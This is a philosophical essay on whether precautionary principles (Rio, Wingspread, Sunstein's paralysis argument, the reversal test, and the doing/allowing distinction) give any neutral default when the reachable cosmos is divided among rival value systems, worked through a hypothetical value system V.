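# Whether precaution has a neutral default when the long-term future is shared out among rival values

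## Sharing out the cosmic future and what precaution asks

A precautionary principle is a rule that calls for protective measures against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. Such rules developed in environmental and health policy, where proof has tended to come late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites the case of asbestos, where it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease. In a case like that, the thing to protect already exists, so a regulator can compare the world with the product to the world without it. The world without it is the baseline, the state of affairs against which a step counts as a change, a harm or a risk. Under a precautionary rule, it is usually also the default, the option that stands unless someone meets a burden of proof against it.

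Philosophers who write about the very long run consider a different sort of decision. If civilisation survives and spreads beyond the solar system, people will have to settle who may use the stars and galaxies within reach, and for what. They will disagree because they hold different value systems, meaning views about what is good that would guide how they use resources. Some of these value systems will look dangerous to everyone else, so precaution seems the obvious response. But almost nothing out there belongs to anybody, so it is hard to say which decision would change the status quo and which would preserve it. Writers on precaution have mostly considered regulation, and hardly anyone has applied their principles to sharing out space.

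### Why the allocation might be permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, that the first periods of space settlement would capture essentially all the resources that civilisation will ever have. He adds that settlement could begin within years or decades if AI drives an explosive industrial expansion. The sun puts out about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, and nearly all usable resources lie outside the solar system. Decisions about who owns these resources are therefore, in the words of Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay in the series, "decisions about almost everything that will ever happen".

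According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft would carry an AI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base on arrival. Whoever launched the first wave could then be present nearly everywhere before anyone else set out.

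Being first could matter because, according to the essay, star systems may be "defence-dominant", meaning that holding one takes far less effort and fewer resources than conquering it. Latecomers would then struggle to push out the first settlers, and the starting distribution could last indefinitely. Owners might sell or give away some of their systems, but the first allocation would determine what they started with. First-come acquisition would favour whoever was strongest at the time, an auction would favour whoever was richest, and a scheme based on principle would preserve its designers' mistakes.

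Defence dominance is the weakest part of this argument. Castles and trenches each favoured the defender for a while, as Forethought concedes, until new ways of attacking overcame them. Defence might keep its advantage if technology eventually stops changing, so that no new weapon upsets the balance, but this is a conjecture about warfare over distances at which nobody has ever fought. MacAskill is not confident that such lasting turning points will come, but thinks they are likely enough to deserve work now. That may be enough for a discussion of precaution, since precautionary principles exist for harms whose likelihood nobody has established. The feature that matters is lock-in, where an arrangement becomes practically impossible to change, though the people in charge may be able to change it and simply never do.

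### Shares, and two ways of getting them wrong

A value system's share is the part of the reachable cosmos that its holders may use as they see fit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example of how shares might work. Most people in the example want a recognisable society that is free, happy and abundant. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge a future by its total wellbeing and so want as many flourishing lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other accessible galaxies. Each group would then get a future close to the best it can imagine, even though the smaller group would hold vastly more territory.

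Few divisions of the cosmos among rival values would go smoothly. Some environmentalists, and some people who care above all about preventing suffering, might want most of it left alone as a permanent nature reserve. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would think the reserve wasted most of what was possible. An empty cosmos is therefore not a neutral default, because one party wants it and another dreads it. MacAskill expects any allocation to be a catastrophe according to some moral views, and writes that "there is often no safe option".

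Two kinds of mistake matter most here. The first is wrongful inclusion, which means granting a share to a value system that uses it for something abhorrent. Forethought asks whether owners of distant resources should be free to create beings that suffer egregiously, and leaves the question open. If owners have that freedom, or if nobody can enforce a ban, a single share could contain more misery than all of history. The harm could also extend beyond the share. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which Alice, who is indifferent to animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who cares about them a great deal, hands over resources. Giving Alice a share gives her the means to make that threat, which leaves Bob worse off whether or not he gives in.

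Wrongful exclusion is the opposite mistake, denying a share to a value system that deserved one. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, offers two reasons to think that our own society is guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it. Most other societies, past and present, have been guilty of it, so ours probably is too. And our practices could be horribly wrong in so many separate ways that there is a real chance at least one of them is, even if each wrong looks unlikely by itself. Williams is writing about present practices, not the cosmos, but if he is right, some view that respectable people now find odd or distasteful may be right about what we are doing wrong, and a body that gave shares only to respectable views would leave it out.

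History has cases of this. In a passage from his 2022 book, reproduced in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, MacAskill gives the example of Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker whom people regarded as a weirdo for campaigning against slavery. Many of Lay's contemporaries mocked the abolitionists. But the example relies on hindsight, and there must have been plenty of eccentrics whom nobody has had reason to regret ignoring. Williams' argument is better support because it does not depend on knowing who turned out to be right. History does show that exclusion can be thorough, whether or not the excluded group had anything to teach. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

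### What Rio and Wingspread ask

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is one of two standard formulations of precaution. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a state may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This is a weak precautionary principle. It rules out one excuse for delay, covers only measures that are worth their cost, and does not specify which measures those are.

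The other text comes from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin, where the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) gathered 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their agreement that when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They added that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should carry the burden of proof, and that decision makers must examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

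The Wingspread Statement is the usual model for a strong precautionary principle, the version that forbids a risky step until its proponent shows that it is safe. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who argues that strong precaution forbids every option, defines it more broadly. Under his definition, the state must regulate whenever there is a possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Most defenders ask for less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that proponents of a step must prove its safety to some threshold, whereas previously opponents had to prove danger to some threshold, and that this is commonly misread as a demand for absolute certainty. Neither Wingspread nor the Encyclopedia specifies how high the threshold should be.

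Both texts rely on a baseline, though in different places. In the Rio Declaration, it is in the words for harm. "Degradation" means becoming worse than before, and damage is irreversible when there is no way back to an earlier condition. "The status quo" can mean either the existing state of the environment or the current policy towards it. Principle 15 protects the state of the environment, and it is aimed at governments that do nothing while a river dies.

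The word "activity" gives the Wingspread statement its baseline, since it implies that somebody proposes to do something and other people merely live nearby. SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), from two months later, contrasts the proponents of an activity with its "victims or potential victims". For an incinerator or a new pesticide, it is clear who belongs to each group and that "no action" means not building the incinerator or not introducing the pesticide. The signatories wanted to change the default. Under the older arrangement, according to a handbook among the environmental-justice papers of California's environmental agency, CalEPA (2016), the public had to prove that a substance was dangerous, and the people who made or used it were "innocent until proven guilty". Wingspread would withhold permission until those makers and users had made their case. This changes the default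 from permission to refusal, but the baseline is still the world before the pesticide. Without that baseline, it is unclear who owes whom a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that whether anyone has "reversed" a burden of proof depends on what the status quo was.

Precaution in toxicology relies on a clear baseline, which is zero exposure. Regulators often have to decide how to treat a substance before they have full information, so they adopt cautious assumptions and replace them when better evidence arrives. For example, they typically take the dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to get an acceptable dose for humans. The direction of the adjustment is uncontroversial because less exposure brings people closer to the condition they were in before the chemical existed. Having no share of the cosmos is comparable to a zero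 dose only if nothing of value depends on the share.

### An illustrative case

Suppose an authority can decide whether a hypothetical value system, V, gets a share of the long-term future. For illustration, there is a 10% chance that V's holders would use their share for something abhorrent, a 10% chance that they would protect something of great worth that no other view would protect, and an 80% chance that they would be harmless and do nothing remarkable. Suppose also that everyone would agree on which outcome was which if they could see it, so the only uncertainty is what V's holders will do. The authority can include V, exclude V, or defer, which means making no lasting allocation until more is known.

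| | V would do something abhorrent (10%) | V would protect something of great worth (10%) | V would be harmless (80%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Include V | Wrongful inclusion | The thing of worth survives | No great harm |
| Exclude V | No abhorrent use | Wrongful exclusion | No great harm |
| Defer | Nothing lasting yet | Nothing lasting yet | Nothing lasting yet |

Including V carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and so does excluding it. The right-hand column rests on an unstated judgement about what counts as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that every harmless value system deserves a share will say that exclusion goes wrong 90% of the time. The example counts only the loss of the irreplaceable thing as a catastrophe, because precautionary principles respond to serious harm and denying a harmless value system a share may not qualify. The example also doesn't specify how bad each catastrophe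 would be, and someone who was sure that one was far worse than the other might not need a default to choose.

The Rio and Wingspread texts were written with pollution in mind, so applying them to V is an extension. Under Rio's weak rule, uncertainty about V's harms is no excuse for failing to guard against them, and uncertainty about V's merits is no excuse for letting something of worth perish. The rule gives no way to choose between these two concerns. The strong rule could, but only once the authority knows who the proponent is. If settling the stars is the activity, then V's holders must show that their share would be safe, and with a 10% chance of something abhorrent they would fail any demanding test. If V's holders were free to go like everyone else, and the authority now proposes to stop them, then the authority is the proponent, and its proposal has a 10% chance of destroying something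 irreplaceable. Deferral looks most like the "no action" of the Wingspread statement, except that somebody has to hold back every group that would otherwise set out. It is therefore unclear which of the three options, if any, counts as doing nothing.

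## Sunstein's argument that precaution forbids every option

An authority that wants to apply the strong principle to V must first decide who the proponent is. Cass Sunstein sees a more basic problem, which also affects ordinary regulation, where the proponent is known, such as someone who wants to sell a pesticide. He argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all".

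### The two premises

The argument is short:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a risk of serious harm, unless someone has shown that the step is safe.
2. In the cases that matter, every option creates a risk of serious harm, and doing nothing is one of the options.
3. The principle therefore forbids every option.

A government always ends up with one option or another, so if both premises are true it cannot obey the principle.

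The first premise is mostly a matter of definition. Under Sunstein's broad definition, a risk counts if it has some minimal scientific plausibility. He did not invent this demanding rule. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that precaution means blocking risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". A European conference on the seas declared that where the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity.

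Sunstein supports the second premise by showing how precautions cause harm. A precaution can deprive people of a benefit, as when long testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them now. It can push people towards another danger. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. It can also be expensive, and some researchers think that people with less money die sooner. They estimate that regulation causes one death for every $7.25 million spent, or every $15 million on another estimate.

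The second premise depends on the point about cost, which applies to nearly every precaution. Without it, the premise would be false in many cases, such as a ban on a dye that only makes sweets brighter, which probably endangers nobody. But the cost estimates are the most doubtful part of the argument. Sunstein does not commit himself to any of them, and he cites economists who think such deaths possible but unlikely. He still concludes that "simply as a logical matter" no society can be highly precautionary about every risk. His examples support the more modest claim that precautions often bring dangers of their own, which makes the strong principle useless in those cases but leaves it usable in others.

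Sunstein's argument also has a gap between its premises, because it needs inaction to count as a step like any other. Friends of the Earth and the seas conference were both talking about activities, and failing to approve a drug is not obviously an activity. If only activities count, the rule gives clear advice: it forbids selling the drug and permits the delay. Sunstein has a fair case in regulation, since a ban is something a state does, and an agency that delays an application knows that patients are waiting. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, though it is a further question whether that distinction can help a body that allocates galaxies.

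### Arsenic in drinking water

One of Sunstein's cases is the 2001 debate in the US government over how much arsenic to permit in drinking water. The existing standard was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had proposed cutting it to 10. On Sunstein's figures, the stricter standard would cost over $200 million and save between 5 and 112 lives each year.

Keeping the old standard might therefore kill 112 people a year, which is a risk of serious harm, so the strong principle forbids it. But if every $7.25 million spent on regulation leads to one death, the new standard's $200 million cost would lead to about 28 deaths, which Sunstein rounds up to 30. At $15 million per death, the figure is 13. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument, also mentions an estimate of $50 million, which would reduce it to 4. The head of the Environmental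 Protection Agency also said that in parts of the West and Midwest, where natural arsenic can exceed 700 parts per billion, the cost of removing it had closed water companies and left people to dig wells with even worse water. So the principle forbids the new standard as well. A compromise at 20 parts per billion would carry some of each danger, and the principle would forbid that too.

Most people who saw these figures would compare them. If the stricter standard saves 112 lives and causes 28 deaths, it looks like a good idea, but if it saves only 5, it looks like a bad one. The strong principle doesn't allow this comparison, because either set of deaths is enough to trigger it.

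The toxicologists' baseline of zero exposure also doesn't work for the wells, because the arsenic in those towns was in the ground before anyone drilled. Sunstein adds that some poisons may be good for people in very small doses. If so, even assuming that less is always safer could lead to deaths.

### Including, excluding and deferring V

Sunstein is writing about regulators, but his argument extends easily to V. Including V and excluding V each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, so the strong principle forbids both. Halving V's share does not help, because the chance of something abhorrent is still 10% and the remaining share is still enormous.

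It is less clear whether the principle forbids deferral, which allocates nothing permanently, so neither 10% risk has come about yet. But Sunstein's strong version of the principle forbids any option that could plausibly end badly, and waiting could. If an authority waits and fails to hold everyone back, the whole allocation may fall to whoever sets out first. If it succeeds, it has more power than any government in history, which is not obviously safe either. Nobody can quantify these dangers, but the strong principle applies even without an estimate.

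The example stipulates the 10% risks, so V's case illustrates the second premise without proving it. The real evidence for the two dangers is weaker. It consists of Forethought's open question about owners who create suffering beings and Williams' argument about unnoticed wrongs, neither of which gives a probability. Both dangers still seem plausible enough to clear the minimal threshold that the argument requires.

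A government that sets the arsenic standard too high can lower it in a few years when better studies arrive, whereas an allocation of the cosmos might be locked in. A mistake about V could therefore be worse, which is a reason to be more careful. But that reason applies equally to including V for ever and excluding it for ever, so it doesn't favour either choice.

### The paradox of precaution

The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm reached a similar conclusion in 2002, in a dispute about treatments to extend human life. They called it the paradox of precaution. The principle requires people to delay a new practice to prevent harm, but the delay also causes harm, through the deaths that the practice would have prevented, so the principle rules out its own application.

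Harris and Holm also argued that uncertainty about genetically modified plants was greatest before anybody had made one. A precautionary rule would have stopped the research at that point, so nobody could have found out whether the plants were dangerous. V has the same problem, because the best evidence of what its holders would do with a share is what they do once they have one.

A reply in the same journal objected that hardly anybody holds the principle Harris and Holm had attacked. Harris and Holm called their version fairly weak, yet it demands measures that rule out harm, such as a moratorium or a prohibition, even when the harm is unlikely. The Rio version covers only cost-effective measures, and the Wingspread version does not specify the measures. Defenders of a precautionary principle can adjust how serious the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and how drastic the response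 should be. With sensible settings, a rule could forbid farmers to plant a new crop across a whole country but let scientists try it in a small field, and the regress would not start.

The reply is right about the texts. It also gives up the strong principle by conceding that a rule demanding very strong evidence of safety will often run into the paradox. Sunstein would accept this, since he exempts the weak versions from his argument and calls them a truism, useful mainly against people who refuse to act until they have proof.

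Adjusting the principle's thresholds does little to settle whether V should get a share. Wrongful inclusion and wrongful exclusion each have a 10% chance, so even if the authority raises the level of evidence required, the principle will apply to both risks or to neither. The same is true of a threshold for seriousness, as long as both outcomes are catastrophes of roughly the same size. A gentler response, such as giving V a share and monitoring it, might help more, though it may not be possible to monitor a distant galaxy. More thorough repairs compare the worst outcomes of the options, but they do without a default altogether.

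### Why the principle seems to help

Sunstein argues that people find strong precaution useful, even though it forbids every option, because they notice only some of the risks. Someone who thinks precaution requires a ban on genetically modified food, for example, has noticed the people the food might harm but overlooked the people cheaper food might save. He lists several habits of mind that cause this. For instance, people pay more attention to vivid dangers than to dull ones, and they forget about probabilities or the knock-on effects of a rule. The two habits that bear on baselines are loss aversion and trust in nature.

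Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy a gain of the same size. What counts as a loss depends on the starting point, which wording can change. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will kill 600 people. Respondents chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain rescue. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die, which suggests a starting point where everybody is alive rather than dead. Only 22% of that group chose the certain option, now described as 400 people dying.

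An authority could do the same thing to V without meaning to. It could describe its decision as awarding V's holders a galaxy, or as not taking away one they would otherwise have reached. Refusing them would feel like withholding a gift under the first description and like confiscation under the second, and no fact about the galaxy determines which is correct.

Other experiments measure how strongly people favour whatever they already have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose among four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance was a sum of money, so all four choices were new. In the other versions, much of it was already in one of the four investments, and switching would cost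 next to nothing. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when the money was already in municipal bonds and 21% when it was already in something else.

The groups were small (only 19 students were in the one that gave the 47%), nobody was playing for real money, and not every option behaved so neatly. Of 66 options across the questionnaire, 46 showed the full pattern, with the most support as the status quo and the least when something else was. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summed up the results in a pair of equations:

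share as status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

An option that a quarter of people would choose from a neutral menu is therefore chosen by about 38% when it is the status quo and about 21% when another option is. The basic effect seems to be real. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with two samples of 311 and 316 Americans, found the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated. The exception was a choice of car colour.

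One of the original questions, which was not among those four, is about dividing a resource. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and the surrounding farms. They were told how much each side needed and what the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that was 100,000 acre-feet, students gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 200,000 they gave 183,000, and when it was 300,000 they gave 200,000. So an extra 200,000 in the old allocation added roughly 50,000 to the new one. This need not be irrational, since the previous commissioner may have known something relevant. But it suggests that a first allocation would influence later ones even if nothing physical prevented a change. No one has allocated the cosmos before, so people who wanted an anchor would have to find one elsewhere, perhaps in who owns what on Earth.

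### Keeping things as they are and not acting

Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so an experiment that seems to show a preference for one might really show a preference for the other. Omission bias is a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. The best-known evidence for it comes from Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), which found that people hesitated to vaccinate a hypothetical child when the vaccine itself could kill, even if the disease was much more likely to.

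A later article, *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), describes the design of one of these experiments. Subjects imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children, and subjects gave the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. A parent who cared only about the child's survival should accept anything up to 9 in 10,000. Most subjects gave a figure well below that. These reluctant subjects averaged about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk. Subjects were much less reluctant when told that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu.

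Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether such studies involve an omission and whether the reluctance is a bias. The choices in these studies were also hypothetical, although other researchers found that mothers who showed the effect more strongly were more resistant to a real vaccine, the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

People probably have two separate tendencies, one towards keeping what exists and one towards not acting. In 1992 Ritov and Baron tried to separate them by describing cases in which keeping the status quo required action. Subjects then favoured giving it up. When both options required action, subjects showed no preference for the status quo, which suggested that status quo bias was largely omission bias. But another researcher found a preference for the status quo where neither option was an omission, and Baron and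 Ritov's own 1994 experiments found one that was independent of omission bias.

On Earth, preserving the status quo and not acting usually amount to the same thing, because leaving a river alone keeps it as it is. In space they would conflict. Someone would have to stop settlers to keep the galaxies empty, whereas letting them leave would take no action and would change nearly everything. Sunstein argues that people get an answer from the strong precautionary principle by overlooking some of the risks. Here even that might not settle the matter, because a person attached to the status quo and a person reluctant to act would overlook different risks and reach opposite answers.

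Trust in nature would at least favour one option, leaving the cosmos empty. Sunstein thinks this trust is mostly a mistake. He cites an estimate that of 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England from ionising radiation, only 25 are due to human sources. He also cites a survey in which 85% of toxicologists rejected the idea that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. But he grants that the trust makes some sense, because nature often consists of systems, and people who interfere with a system can cause damage they did not foresee. That is a good reason for caution about a forest, where thousands of species depend on one another. It mostly doesn't apply to a barren planet, which has nothing like that as far as anyone knows.

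None of these experiments shows that loss aversion or faith in nature makes people like the precautionary principle. Sunstein gives examples to support that claim but does not test it. He also concedes that a one-sided rule may do some good if officials are already biased in the other direction, for instance because they ignore dangers many years ahead. To defend V this way, someone would have to know which mistake the authority was likely to make if left to itself.

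### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to tell a reasonable preference for the status quo from a biased one. Their reversal test applies to any proposal to change something that comes in degrees. If a person thinks that an increase and a decrease would both have bad consequences overall, they owe an explanation of why the present level cannot be improved. If they have none, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

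Bostrom and Ord's example is a safe way to make people more intelligent. Many who oppose it would also oppose making people less intelligent, which implies that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which any small change makes things worse. Very few possible levels are like that, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours were one. The test does not prove that the person is wrong, and they discuss several good answers to it, including that evolution has tuned the quantity in question or that the burden of changing would outweigh the benefit. The second may be why the United States has not gone metric.

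This test is hard to run on V's share of the cosmos. Someone who opposes giving V a share would next have to consider a smaller share than V has now, but V has none. The test does work when applied to everything that V's holders control, including what they own on Earth. Someone who thinks it would be bad if they controlled more can then say whether it would be good if they controlled less. If the answer is no, that person should explain why V's holders control exactly the right amount today.

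This is a fair question, but it has easy answers. One is that taking people's homes would violate their rights, and the reversal test deals only with consequences. Another is that the proposed increase, from a few towns to a galaxy, is enormous. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because an optimum is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed one way of passing it. Clarke's subject is enhancement, but the test also seems to be of little use for an unallocated cosmos.

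Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, is more helpful here because of what it assumes about the status quo. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everybody's brain. A therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and most people would take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody interferes. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord argue that, if so, raising intelligence would have been good even without the poison.

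The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of something and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two normally coincide, since intelligence stays roughly where it is if people leave it alone, so Bostrom and Ord have to add a poison to make them differ. With the cosmos they already differ, at least once anybody can build the spacecraft. Nobody owns anything out there now, but without intervention whoever arrives first will take it. Anyone defending the status quo therefore has to say which meaning they intend.

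### What conservatism about value could protect

Some attachment to what exists may be reasonable. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a bar of chocolate and could then swap. If already holding a gift had made no difference, about half the students should have wanted to trade, but about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that this might not be a mistake, because people may have grown fond of their mugs.

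The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a stronger claim in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He held that people have a reason to preserve a valuable thing because it is that particular thing, and not only because of how much value it contains. A museum that could destroy a fine painting to get a slightly finer one would therefore have some reason to refuse, though a big enough improvement could outweigh it. Jacob Nebel argued in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that some preferences for the status quo are rational and that this kind of conservatism can explain why. If that is right, a person can pass the reversal test by saying that the present state contains things worth keeping, without claiming that it is the best one.

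Cohen's view protects things that already exist and have value. Nobody's future share of an unallocated cosmos qualifies, because nobody has one yet. V's holders and any traditions they keep up do exist, but how much that helps them depends on whether the thing of great worth that V might protect also exists already, which the example leaves open. If it is, for example, a way of life that only V's holders practise and that would die out without a share, Cohen's view gives the authority a reason against exclusion, beyond the value of the thing itself. If it is something that V's holders would create in a million years' time, the view gives no such reason, and losing the thing counts only as missing a future benefit.

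The stars and galaxies exist too, and someone who finds them valuable as they are could use Cohen's view to defend a cosmic nature reserve. They would have to give enormous weight to the reason for conserving them, because the alternative could be whole galaxies full of flourishing lives, a much bigger improvement than a slightly finer painting. Conservatism about value has a stronger case with the Earth, its species and its cultures, and it might support a rule that no allocation may destroy them. That rule would still leave nearly all of the usable resources to allocate.

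## What doing nothing can mean for a body that allocates

In Bostrom and Ord's story of the poisoned water, keeping intelligence at its present level and leaving events alone were different policies. Moral philosophers also often use "doing nothing" to mean not starting anything that harms somebody. An authority that wants to do nothing about V therefore has to choose among three policies. It can keep things as they are, so that still nobody owns anything outside the solar system. It can take no action and let events take their course. Or it can avoid starting any harm, which permits some actions and rules out others.

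The meaning of "start no harm" depends on how V's holders would travel. They may need the authority to grant them spacecraft and launch energy, or they may have already set off in ships they built themselves.

| Policy | If V's holders need a grant | If V's holders are already on their way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep things as they are | Refuse V and stop everyone else, so the cosmos stays empty | Turn V back and stop everyone else, so the cosmos stays empty |
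| Make no move | V stays at home and other groups take whatever they can reach | V and other groups take whatever they can reach |
| Start no harm | Refuse the grant | Let V carry on |

Nobody seems to have worked out what doing nothing would mean for a body that allocates outer space. The philosophers who developed the relevant ideas were writing about drowning swimmers, pollution and the death penalty.

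The result of doing nothing depends on what the authority has already built. The table assumes that ships get away unless officers stop them. If the authority had instead built machines that destroy any ship without a licence, doing nothing would leave them running and nobody would get out.

### Starting a harm and letting one happen

The British philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, asked when one person is "the agent" of harm to another. People think of a death as the end of a sequence of events, such as a poisoning, and the agent is whoever started that sequence or keeps it going. Someone who could have interrupted it but did not has allowed the death. In one of her cases, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide hears of another person in danger elsewhere. The driver is permitted to leave that person to die. In another case, a man is trapped on the only road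 to the beach, in no danger unless the driver runs him over. The driver is not permitted to run him over, although again one person would die and five would live.

Foot explained the difference by distinguishing people's rights against interference from the rights they sometimes have to goods or services. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than withholding help, so a reason that justifies letting a man die may not justify killing him. She did not equate this distinction with the one between acting and not acting. She thought that turning off a respirator, though an act, could be morally the same as letting the patient die, and that it would make no difference if the machine had to be turned on again every morning. By the same reasoning, it should not matter morally whether V's licence to settle space lapses each year unless the authority renews it or continues until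 the authority revokes it, though this determines whether V keeps the licence if the authority does nothing.

An authority whose rule is to start no harm would refuse to help V's holders in one case and let them proceed in another. If they need ships, supplying them starts a sequence with a 10% chance of ending in something abhorrent. Refusing withholds a service, and if the thing of great worth then perishes, it will be from whatever already threatened it. If V's holders are already on their way, the authority did not start the voyage. Stopping them would be interference and would make the authority the agent of any loss that followed.

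Permission is only a default here, because Foot accepted that rights against interference can be overridden, for example by destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. A 10% chance of more misery than in all of history might well be enough to override them. She also thought that people may divert a harmful sequence in some cases where they may not start one. They may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but they may turn an existing flood towards an area where fewer would drown. An authority that found V's ships under way might therefore be free to steer them towards a smaller region, even if it were not permitted to destroy them.

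The advice to refuse a grant is less secure than it looks. In an earlier article, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Foot divided allowing into two kinds. One is forbearing to prevent something, such as leaving a tap to drip. The other is enabling, which means removing an obstacle that was holding events back, such as opening a door so that an animal gets out, or giving someone money that allows him to get back on his feet. A grant to V closely resembles the gift of money. If enabling is a kind of allowing, then an authority that gives V ships merely allows whatever V does with them, and a rule against starting harm gives it no reason to refuse. Foot mentioned enabling only to set it aside, along with "giving permission, which involves the idea of authority", although permission is most of what a body that allocates galaxies has to give.

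*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) describes an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator will use them on civilians, and will buy them from a competitor if the trader declines. Most people think the trader should decline. MacAskill and Mogensen think this is because selling the weapons would be a way of doing harm, even though somebody else fires them. By the same reasoning, supplying V's ships would be doing harm if V's holders used them for something abhorrent. But the trader knows what the dictator will do, whereas V is eight times as likely to be harmless as abhorrent. The case supports refusing a grant to a value system with known intentions better than it supports refusing V.

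### Bennett's count of the alternatives

In *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett distinguished what happens "because he did" from what happens "because he didn't", without relying on sequences. MacAskill and Mogensen set out the later version of his test, which starts with all the ways a person could have moved. The next step is to find the least specific fact about the person's behaviour that would complete an explanation of the outcome. If that fact rules out most of the possible movements, the person made the outcome happen. If it leaves most of them open, the person allowed it.

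Suppose a child drowns in a bath. If a man held her under, he killed her. The explanation of her death has to mention that he held her under, and very few of the movements he could have made would have done that. If he instead found her drowning and left her, he let her die. The explanation then needs only the fact that he did not pull her out, which would have been true of almost anything he did.

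Bennett's test gives a surprising result when a harm depends on someone staying still. In one example, Henry is in a sealed room full of electric dust. If he stays still, the dust will settle, close a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent this, so on Bennett's test Henry makes the explosion happen if he stays still, though many philosophers think he merely lets Bill die.

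An authority could be in Henry's position. Suppose V's fleet is so poorly organised that almost anything the authority did that week, from an audit to a change in the launch timetable, would keep the fleet at home. If the authority did nothing and the fleet left, then by Bennett's test the authority made it leave. If only a blockade could have stopped the fleet, the authority allowed it to leave. The classification therefore depends on how easily V's plans could fall through, which seems a poor basis for a default. It is also unclear how to count the options of a committee, which acts through votes and orders.

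Bennett would not have wanted the authority to rely on the result anyway. Foot lists him among the philosophers who deny that it matters morally whether people die from what someone does or from what someone fails to do.

### Whether precaution rests on the distinction

Sunstein's argument that precaution forbids everything treats inaction as a risky step like any other. Marion Hourdequin (2007), in *Doing, Allowing, and Precaution*, argues that some versions of the precautionary principle seem to assume the opposite. Environmental policy generally treats driving a species to extinction as worse than failing to save one that is declining through no fault of ours. It also treats polluting the air with chemicals that trigger asthma as worse than failing to remove pollen. A precautionary rule might stop a town from building a badly ventilated school where there is a lot of radon, a radioactive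 gas that seeps out of the ground. But Hourdequin points out that the rule would not require the town to protect people from radon in general.

Precaution based on the difference between doing and allowing is not the same as attachment to the status quo. A warming climate changes the present state whatever the cause, so someone who wants to keep things as they are has the same reason to stop it either way. Someone who cares about the difference between doing and allowing has more reason to stop the warming if people caused it.

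Her opponents favour risk-tradeoff analysis, which means adding up the risks on every side, whatever their source, and reducing the total. One opponent, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, writes that "there is no such thing as noninterference". On this view, a death from radon is as bad as a death from someone else's cigarette smoke, and money should go wherever it prevents more deaths.

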